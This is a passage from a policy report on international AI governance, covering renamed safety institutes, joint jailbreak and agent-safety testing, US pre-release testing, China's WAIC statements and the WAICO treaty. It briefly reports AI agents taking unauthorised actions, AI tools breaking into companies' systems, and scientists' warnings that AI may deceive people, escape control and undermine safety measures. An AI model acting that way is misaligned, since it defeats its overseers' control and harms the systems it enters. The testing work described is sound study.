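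All ten members remain, but the word "safety" has disappeared from the names of the network and its two oldest institutes.

| Body | First name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute (2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute (2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (2026) |
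| Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

The network's stated purpose changed along with its name. At the launch, members wanted "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which announced the new name, describes a shared focus on the science of measurement and presents public trust as a way to speed up AI adoption. Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time. The new wording may have been a concession to keep the United States in the network, though no member has said so. It need not change the technical work much, since a test for hacking ability is the same under either name, but a body whose purpose is measurement has less reason to say when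 a result is alarming.

China is not a member of the network. Its counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese researchers presented in Paris around the time of the February 2025 summit. The association is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, rather than a new government laboratory. It gives foreign institutes a contact in China, but Chinese experts do not take part in the network's joint tests. They are represented on the advisory panel of Bengio's report.

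### Testing the same models together

Network members have published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces what each institute did in them. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in 2024. Two larger exercises followed in 2025, and the United States took part in neither. All three were mainly meant to improve testing methods.

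In the second exercise, which Singapore led, the institutes tested whether a model's safeguards hold up when people write to it in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that they started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). They translated these into nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, and gave them to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human annotators checked its verdicts.

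Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, usually by no more than 10 to 15%. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In some languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave partly harmful instructions. The institutes ran most of the tests only once and had few annotators for most languages, so small differences between languages mean little.

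The third exercise tested agents. For its first part, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two models 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information, in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real damage. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap. For instance, an agent might have to post tweets from a file in which one tweet included a password. The agent passed if it left the password out or asked the user what to do.

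The better model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23%. Even the best results were lower than those for jailbreaking, the weakest category in the previous exercise. This suggests that models are less safe as agents than as chatbots, but the scores exaggerate the danger. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, and in some cases if it was unable to carry one out. In English, the agents failed to execute about 30% of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore doesn't distinguish unsafe agents from incompetent ones, so a more capable agent could score higher without being more careful.

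The second part concerned hacking. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two sets of security puzzles, and varied the settings to see which ones affected the scores. Most had little effect. Doubling one model's budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) barely improved its score. The choice of puzzles mattered far more. One model solved more than half of the easier set with a small token budget, but only about 8% of the harder set.

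This result is relevant to the shared risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul. If two governments set the same limit on hacking ability but used different puzzles to test it, one might find a model safe and the other might find it dangerous. They would have to agree on the test for the limit to mean the same thing in both countries.

Network members have since made some progress on this. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what they had agreed on by February 2026, including that evaluators should state what a test is for, make it repeatable and report how uncertain the results are. They had not settled how much to publish about dangerous abilities, or whether a test should start from a theory of how an ability would lead to harm. Later that year they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators,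 according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get a model to show its full ability and keep records, but not which results should stop a release.

The network's members also share the work unevenly. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any models. There is no record that Canada ran any either, so a lack of money is not the whole explanation, and either country may have preferred its role. The automated judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers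 live, is not a member of the network.

### Who lets the institutes in

The joint exercises mostly used models whose weights anyone can download, so the institutes needed nobody's permission. Governments worry more about unreleased models, which the institutes usually need the developer's consent to test. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Google let the British institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it.

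The European Union's AI Act, a law that did not come from a summit, gives the AI Office the power to evaluate general-purpose models, including by demanding access to them. The AI Office is therefore the only member of the network that clearly does not have to rely on a company's goodwill.

The American government has recently taken a closer interest in unreleased models, but has given the leading role to a different agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains an executive order of June 2026, which works in three steps:

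1. National security officials design a secret test of models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, decides which models exceed the limit.
3. Developers that take part let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before giving them to selected partners.

The scheme is voluntary. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration settled the details in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The administration did not publish the details, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The federation objected that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes.

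A company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from the White House. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. These requests delayed or limited actual releases, which none of the network's published exercises did. But they concerned national security, and the test results are secret, so allies can't learn much from them. Summit participants had hoped that the institutes would share what they learned with one another.

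### Washington's small institute

CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the standards agency has filled in. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money.

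Its technical work has continued. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for both good and harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale developed it under a research agreement with the institute dating from February 2025, and the government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. The partnership has outlasted two changes of name, although this time the company announced the results.

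A bill in Congress could make the institute more secure by establishing it in law. A committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million in an amendment, which he withdrew until the committee had a better idea of the cost. If the bill passed, a president could no longer simply abolish the institute, but Congress would still have to approve the funding each year.

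### Funds and platforms from Paris and New Delhi

The hosts of the later summits preferred to start funds and platforms. Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, began at the Paris summit with $400 million in commitments from governments, charities and companies. That is forty times CAISSI's budget for 2026, but it has to last more than a year. Current AI supports open data and software for public uses and was not set up to test dangerous models. The Paris summit also produced the International Energy Agency's observatory on AI and energy, which the agency launched in April 2025 as promised.

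The Trusted AI Commons from the New Delhi summit has less support, since the declaration gives it no budget, staff or opening date. A good public collection of tests would help countries that can't afford to write their own. But the tests will need replacing as models improve, and the governments in New Delhi didn't make anyone responsible for doing so.

### A lasting result that leans on Britain

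The report and the institutes are arguably the summits' most lasting result. The report has a secretariat to organise its next edition, and the institutes' network has a coordinator to organise its next meeting. The ministers' plan for risk thresholds, which lapsed, had nobody in such a role. The American institute has survived a change of president and the British one a change of government. Both kept testing models while the governments at the summits stopped mentioning severe risk.

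But much of this depends on Britain, which commissioned the report, provides much of its secretariat, coordinates the network and pays for a far larger institute than the American one. If a future British government lost interest, the report and the network could lose their organisers in the same budget. None of the summit texts obliges Britain to continue or anyone else to take over. Singapore has led much of the joint testing and could run more of it, but it would have less influence than Britain when asking American companies to show it an unreleased model.

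The institutes' survival is also weak evidence of their power. They have made tests better and easier to compare, and they give governments some means of questioning what companies claim. In most countries they still can't insist on seeing a model before its release, and they can't stop a release no matter what they find.

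## What the Shanghai conference issues, and who attends

China does not belong to the network of safety institutes, but many governments send officials to its World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). The event combines a trade fair, expert forums and a diplomatic meeting that the Chinese government organises. Each conference since 2024 has produced an official text that deals partly with safety. None of these texts lists signatories, so it is hard to tell whether anyone except China has agreed to them.

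### A trade fair with a diplomatic meeting attached

The fair is by far the largest part of the conference. More than 1,100 companies took part in July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). It estimated that the conference led to about 20 billion yuan in intended purchases, a quarter more than the year before. At the closing ceremony, agreements were signed for 32 AI projects in Shanghai, worth more than 40.9 billion yuan (about $6 billion).

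Samm Sacks of the American research institute New America described the conference's layout in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by five specialists. Many visitors went to see the humanoid robots in the exhibition hall, while officials and academics spoke in a separate building across the street.

The conference began as a way for Shanghai to carry out national industrial policy. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Shanghai's government soon followed with its own plan, and the first conference took place in 2018 (Thome, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, 2026). In a letter to the opening, President Xi Jinping wrote that AI would raise new issues in law, security, employment and ethics, and that countries should explore them together. But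 the city's action plan for 2019–2021 treated the conference mainly as a way to attract resources for innovation.

The diplomatic part took its present form in 2024, when the organisers added a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Nine national ministries and agencies hosted the event with the city, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024). Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, gave the opening speech. Ministers and officials from more than 30 countries discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety at a roundtable, according to *AI Safety in China* by Concordia AI, a Beijing research institute that works on AI safety and holds its own forum at the conference.

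This was eight months after the Bletchley summit. China had attended that summit but had no say over its guest list or agenda, and it may have wanted a meeting where it decided both. That is only an inference from the dates, however, and Xi's 2018 letter shows that the interest in cooperation predated the summit.

### Who comes, and who has stopped coming

The diplomatic meeting grew quickly between 2025 and 2026.

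| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese leader at the opening | Premier Li Qiang | President Xi Jinping |
| Foreign leaders and envoys | Anne Bouverot, the French president's AI envoy | The president of Kazakhstan; the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand |
| UN Secretary-General António Guterres | By video | In person |
| Diplomatic meeting | More than 30 countries and international organisations, besides China | About 80 countries and international organisations |
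| Exhibitors | More than 800 companies | More than 1,100 companies |

The figures for 2025 come from Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reported on Guterres' message and Bouverot's speech. For 2026, the Shanghai government also counted official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations at the conference as a whole. News reports sometimes shorten this to "more than 100 countries", which omits the organisations and makes the number of countries look slightly higher.

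Attending the conference commits a government to very little. A country may send a deputy minister to Shanghai because it is interested in Chinese investment, Chinese models or the other guests, and it need not agree with anything the host publishes.

Americans were once among the conference's main attractions. Musk debated the future of AI there in 2019 with Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, spoke in a later year. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, came in 2025. But the American government sent no delegation that year, and xAI was the only major American AI developer to send staff, according to The Scam Lab's *China's AI Blueprint* (2025), a blog post that retells a Wired report. Thome found that none of the prominent Western technologists and former officials from earlier years came in 2026.

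Some American researchers still take part. Sacks attended in 2026, as did Paul Triolo, an analyst who spoke on a panel about international cooperation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office, among the speakers for its 2026 forum. But the conference lacks people who could make promises for a leading American company or the American government. An agreement reached in Shanghai would therefore leave out most of the developers whose models worry governments, just as the Seoul Declaration left out China.

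### Two texts by an unnamed "we"

The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (July 2024) is written as though many parties had adopted it. An unidentified "we" agrees to promote rules on data protection, resolves to strengthen cybersecurity and decides to "jointly combat" the use of AI to manipulate public opinion. These verbs are at least as firm as the ones governments used at Bletchley Park, but the Bletchley hosts published a list of the governments involved.

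Accounts differ on whose declaration it was. Concordia AI (2024) reported that Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, announced it at the opening. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) credited the city with releasing it, while Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) treated it as a statement of China's position. Thome refers to "signatories", but the official text names none. Its last paragraph looks forward to "positive responses" from governments, scientists, industry and others around the world, which suggests that governments had not already adopted it.

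The safety section starts with data security and privacy. It then calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and encourages countries to set up testing based on levels of risk. The declaration also promises cooperation against hacking, disinformation, and the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime. It does not mention biological weapons or models that escape human control, although ministers had described both in Seoul six weeks earlier. No country is on record as having accepted the declaration, so none can be held to it.

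The authorship of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, July 2025) is also unclear. The plan names the conference itself as the publisher. In *A new paradigm*, an opinion article in China Daily, Liu (2025) called it a joint initiative of "China and global partners", but the official text does not identify the partners. Concordia AI observed that the central government had not issued the plan directly, and that the ministers' meeting at the same conference had produced no immediate results.

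The plan has 13 points, most of them about development. They cover computing infrastructure, open-source software, data, energy, public services and help for poorer countries. Point 10 deals with safety, and it is more practical than the declaration of the year before. It calls for:

- timely risk assessments and a widely recognised framework for managing the risks
- a system for testing AI, with stricter treatment for riskier uses
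- sharing information about threats, and preparing for emergencies
- more research on making AI systems safe and understandable
- ways to trace AI services, so that officials can find out who has misused them

The plan also calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities and for "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, regulators in Brazil could accept a Chinese laboratory's test of a model without repeating it. That would save money for countries with few experts, but they would have to trust the laboratory, and the safety institutes' joint exercises have shown how much a result can depend on the choice of test.

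Nearly every sentence of point 10 begins with "We need to". The plan has no dates or budget, and Concordia AI found no government body responsible for carrying it out. Among other things, the plan called for two United Nations bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, to start work soon, and both were active by July 2026. But governments had already promised these bodies in the UN's Global Digital Compact, which the plan cites, so they would probably exist without the plan. Li's proposal at the same conference for a global AI cooperation organisation led more clearly to a result, the treaty of July 2026.

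### The chair's statement of July 2026

In 2026 China chose a more modest form, a chair's statement. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) reproduces the 15-point text. In remarks that Webull (2026) published in translation, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China, as host, had summarised the participants' main views after extensive consultation. A chair's statement needs nobody else's approval, but Lin said this one represented an international consensus.

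The timing makes that hard to believe. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) announced the statement's release at its briefing on 17 July, the day the conference opened. The High-Level Meeting took place on 18 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). Any consultation must have happened mostly beforehand, and delegates at the meeting could hardly have changed a text already released. The Bletchley Declaration also came out on the first day of its summit, but governments had negotiated and endorsed it.

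Four of the 15 points are about safety:

7. Governments should develop laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, manage AI according to its level of risk, prevent misuse, and make sure that AI "always remains under human control".
8. More powerful frontier models could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. The world's leading AI companies should therefore be prudent in research and development, give their models the necessary guardrails, deploy them safely and guard against systemic risks.
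9. AI agents need clear limits on what they may decide and do. There should be ways to trace their behaviour and to raise an alert when something goes wrong.
10. Countries should act together against misuse by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups, and set up global mechanisms for managing crises.

In Point 8, the most politically interesting one, China asks companies to develop their models with prudence. Many of the companies it means are American and had stayed away the year before, though the request presumably covers Chinese developers too. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos had given some reason for the request. But China doesn't define prudence or propose a test for it, so a company could easily claim that it already complies.

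Point 9 describes a real problem fairly precisely. A system that traced agents' actions and raised alerts might have helped OpenAI notice the Medicare breach sooner. The statement leaves open who would run such a system or receive its alerts.

Yao (2026), in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, argues that the statement's points on large models, agents and infrastructure show AI governance moving from general principles to specific problems. That is true compared with the 2024 declaration, which mentions none of the three. But Yao is secretary-general of a governance centre launched at the 2025 conference, and so not a neutral reader. The statement is also still less specific about dangerous abilities than the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

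| | Shanghai Declaration (2024) | Action Plan (2025) | Chair's Statement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In whose name? | An unnamed "we" | An unnamed "we", under the conference's name | China, as host |
| Signatories listed | None | None | None |
| Main safety subjects | Data, cybersecurity, disinformation, terrorism | Testing, sharing information on threats, tracing misuse | Human control, critical infrastructure, agents, misuse |
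| Biological or chemical weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Deadline or outside check | None | None | None |

### Xi's speech and "loss of control"

The Chair's Statement attracted less attention than Xi's opening speech, his first at the conference. The full text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), is organised around four principles: openness, security, respect for different cultures and better global governance. On security, Xi asked for the same laws, monitoring and emergency systems as point 7 of the statement. Near the end, he added that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

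Chinese officials have long said that AI should be "controllable" (*kekong*). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin research institute, pointed out in DigiChina that this word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. "Loss of control" (*shikong*) is more specific, and probably refers to AI systems that go wrong. Xi had given a similar warning in January about future technologies in general, but according to Arcesati, this was the first time he was known to have applied it to AI.

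Specialists disagree about how much the phrase implies. Arcesati doubted that China's leaders share Western safety researchers' worries about models with goals of their own. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to treat human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power. But Xi also distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, and "inherent" could refer to flaws in the models themselves.

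Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, put more weight on where the safety passage came in Xi's speech. Chinese leaders used to mention safety briefly at the end of a speech, if at all, but Xi gave it a prominent place. Lu argued that the risks seemed distant while Chinese models lagged behind, but that as China approaches the frontier, it needs to show foreign customers and governments that it takes those risks seriously. On this account, the change is real but partly commercial. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected practical consequences soon, including more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers may publish.

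The most sceptical assessment came from Alvin Wang Graylin, one of four contributors to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Graylin's contacts close to the Chinese regulators said that in practice "safety" still meant information security and keeping politically sensitive content out of AI's answers. Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress in Beijing, and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists had better prospects. Kristy Loke, another contributor, thought Xi's two kinds of risk corresponded fairly well to the Western categories of misalignment and misuse.

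Later events support Graylin's forecast less than the others. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the risks of combining AI with biology. That month, a Chinese standards committee also published a new version of its AI safety framework. Officials may have started preparing both before July, so the speech may not have caused either. But regulators were evidently willing to discuss loss of control explicitly.

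Xi also complained about the United States without naming it. Immediately after calling for human control of AI, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. American governments have cited national security to justify restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Graylin and colleagues reported that several Chinese developers made a similar complaint, arguing that a shortage of computing power leaves them less for safety testing. That may be true, but the developers also want the chips to train larger models, and a company short of computing power chooses what to cut.

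In the speech, Xi said that within five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes, set up AI cooperation centres with six regional and international groups, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese system that warns of dangerous weather. These were the firmest promises in the speech. They are one government's promises, with numbers and a date, so anyone can check in 2031 whether China has kept them. None of them concerns frontier safety, and Xi attached no number or date to preventing loss of control.

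### The initiative on AI agents

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a separate proposal at the conference on the same day. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration and other parties proposed Global Cooperation Initiative* (2026) gives its full name as the Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents. The proposal calls for common technical standards, shared infrastructure and cross-border cooperation on data, according to MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026). It also includes ethical safeguards and safety measures covering an agent's whole lifecycle.

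If a shopper in Thailand uses an agent to buy goods from a Chinese manufacturer's agent, each agent needs a way to check whom the other represents, and the seller's agent needs a way to check how much the buyer's may spend. If the payment goes wrong, someone must be able to reconstruct what both agents did. Shared standards could meet these needs, and would also make it easier to trace an agent that had broken into a website.

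They would also help Chinese companies sell agents abroad, particularly if Chinese engineers wrote the standards. This doesn't make the proposal less useful for safety, since many successful technical standards started with a company or country that stood to gain from them. But other governments can ignore the initiative. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, noted that it has a section on respecting different models of governance, which presumably leaves each country free to decide what its own agents may do.

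The National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and other departments issued another plan that day, on international cooperation in AI development. It covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source software, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

### What the experts discuss

Researchers usually speak more plainly at the conference's forums than governments do in its official texts. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, when the conference held more than 100 smaller forums in total. Safety became more prominent in 2025, when the organisers devoted one of the main sessions to it for the first time.

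The China AI Safety and Development Association, the Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes, ran that session. Yu Xiaohui, head of CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The association also presented an updated version of the Chinese industry commitments. In another session, the computer scientist Zheng Nanning warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed "the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the party's leading body, on AI three months earlier.

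At the same conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported research institute, published a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI. It sets thresholds of the kind that companies promised in Seoul. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, deception, and models that copy themselves, and they have two levels, an early warning indicator and a red line. The laboratory also tested 18 models against them. The framework is meant as a guide for developers and does not oblige any company to stop at a red line, but it shows that Chinese researchers were working on thresholds in the same year that governments dropped them in Paris.

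#### The Shanghai statement of 2025

The bluntest warning came from a private meeting just before the 2025 conference. It was one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists from China and the West. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute from 22 to 25 July, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, and the main conference opened the next day. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists five meetings so far, in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026.

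The participants warned of growing evidence that "advanced future AI systems may deceive humans and escape our control". They added that some existing systems already showed an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They made three requests:

1. developers of frontier AI should provide assurance that their systems are safe;
2. countries should commit to red lines for the behaviour of AI systems, in a form that others can verify;
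3. governments and companies should invest in AI that is safe by design.

Unlike the official Shanghai texts, the statement has named signatories. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks* reported that more than 20 experts signed with Hinton. They signed as individuals, so the statement commits no government and probably no company.

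It also had access to senior officials. Shortly before the conference, Hinton met Chen, the Shanghai party secretary and a Politburo member, and during it he met a vice minister of science and technology. The official accounts record agreement that AI should be safe and that countries should cooperate, but not which dangers they discussed. Hinton's public speeches that week were mostly about losing control of AI, and Concordia AI thought he probably raised it in private too.

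#### Agents and infrastructure in 2026

The 2026 forums focused on agents and critical infrastructure. At the smaller sessions that Sacks attended, speakers asked whether agents should have legal status and liability, and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes a closed meeting that the China AI Safety and Development Association held on 18 July. On 19 July Concordia AI launched a new version of its system for monitoring the risks of frontier models. By August Concordia AI was reporting that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold.

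Graylin found unprompted support among several participants for an international standard on safety evaluation, similar to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Speakers at one session went further and argued that China and the United States could cooperate without trusting each other or adopting the same laws. They said the two countries could agree on a common vocabulary for accidents, a common form for reporting them, and a set of tests that both would recognise. As a precedent, they cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union made to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies.

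### Safety discussion and salesmanship

Triolo, writing in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, believes the conference has become a serious place to discuss safety. Triolo describes a division of labour among Chinese institutions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools for testing models, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how governments should respond. In Triolo's view, China was building a network instead of a single safety institute, so foreign experts were mistaken when they used to ask where the institute was. The conference lets foreigners meet most of the network's members in a few days.

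But Triolo concedes that there is little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory has legal authority to demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it might have to judge its competitors. Triolo had been too optimistic before. According to The Scam Lab, the analyst told Wired in 2025 that China, Singapore, Britain and the European Union would together lead efforts to build guardrails for frontier models. None of the main texts issued at the conference a year later came from such a coalition.

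The other view is that safety is a respectable theme for an event with different purposes. Thome describes the conference as a way to promote Chinese technology and Beijing's bid to lead global AI governance. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, similarly reported that Beijing was using "open source" and "inclusive AI" to promote its vision of governance. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model on the eve of the 2026 conference. The new training places and cooperation centres may well lead developing countries to use more Chinese AI, and Schaefer sees the whole offer partly as a way to make other countries dependent on it.

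These two views are compatible, since they mostly describe different parts of the event. A better test of the conference's seriousness is whether the experts' warnings reach the official texts. Three of the warnings from 2025 are easy to trace:

| Warning or request in 2025 | In Xi's speech of 2026? | In the Chair's Statement of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI could escape human control | Yes, as "loss of control" | Only as a call to keep AI under human control |
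| AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons | No | No |
| Countries should agree on red lines that others can verify | No | No |

Officials adopted the general concern but left out the requests that would have required a decision. The summit series has a similar record, and in 2026 it was arguably worse. The New Delhi declaration contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety", while China devoted four points of its statement to the dangers of AI. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University, asked for more in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), drawing on tests in which Britain's institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

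China could issue its four points easily, though, because it didn't have to persuade anyone to accept them. India had to find wording that 89 countries, including the United States, would endorse. If China had asked the delegations at its High-Level Meeting to endorse points 7 to 10, it would have learned how much support the points had, and some governments might have insisted on clearer wording. The only document it asked governments to sign that week was the treaty founding the cooperation organisation.

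## The treaty signed in Shanghai: the World AI Cooperation Organization

That treaty, the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is the only legally binding instrument to come out of the summits or the Shanghai conference. It founds an organisation with a council, a secretariat and a budget, and members will have to pay yearly contributions. It does not seem to impose any AI safety obligations on them. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, analysed its main articles and describes no duty to test a model, report an accident or restrain a developer.

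### From Li Qiang's proposal to 38 founding members

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. It had no treaty or members yet, but Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* treated it as already launched. The article described it as a rival to Western rule-making that would set standards on safety, ethics and interoperability with developing countries in mind. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, and in June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

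Twenty-nine countries signed the treaty on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, while Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended as a guest. Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July, mostly through their ambassadors in Beijing, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table follows the list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, which counts Russia under Asia.

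| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
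| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026) reported the figure from a foreign ministry briefing, where the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did not name the newest member.

The membership hardly overlaps with that of the early summits. Only four of the 28 countries that first endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are among the 37 in the table: Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya. Kenya is also the only one that belongs to the network of safety institutes. Thailand's prime minister came to the conference, but Thailand is not on the list. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's land and people, but their populations add up to about 40% of the world's, and China alone accounts for a large part of that.

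### When the treaty starts to bind

Under Article 15, the Agreement enters into force after three ratifications, and it will then bind only the states that have ratified it. The Chinese government nevertheless calls every signatory a founding member, and SESEC's list is headed "Member States".

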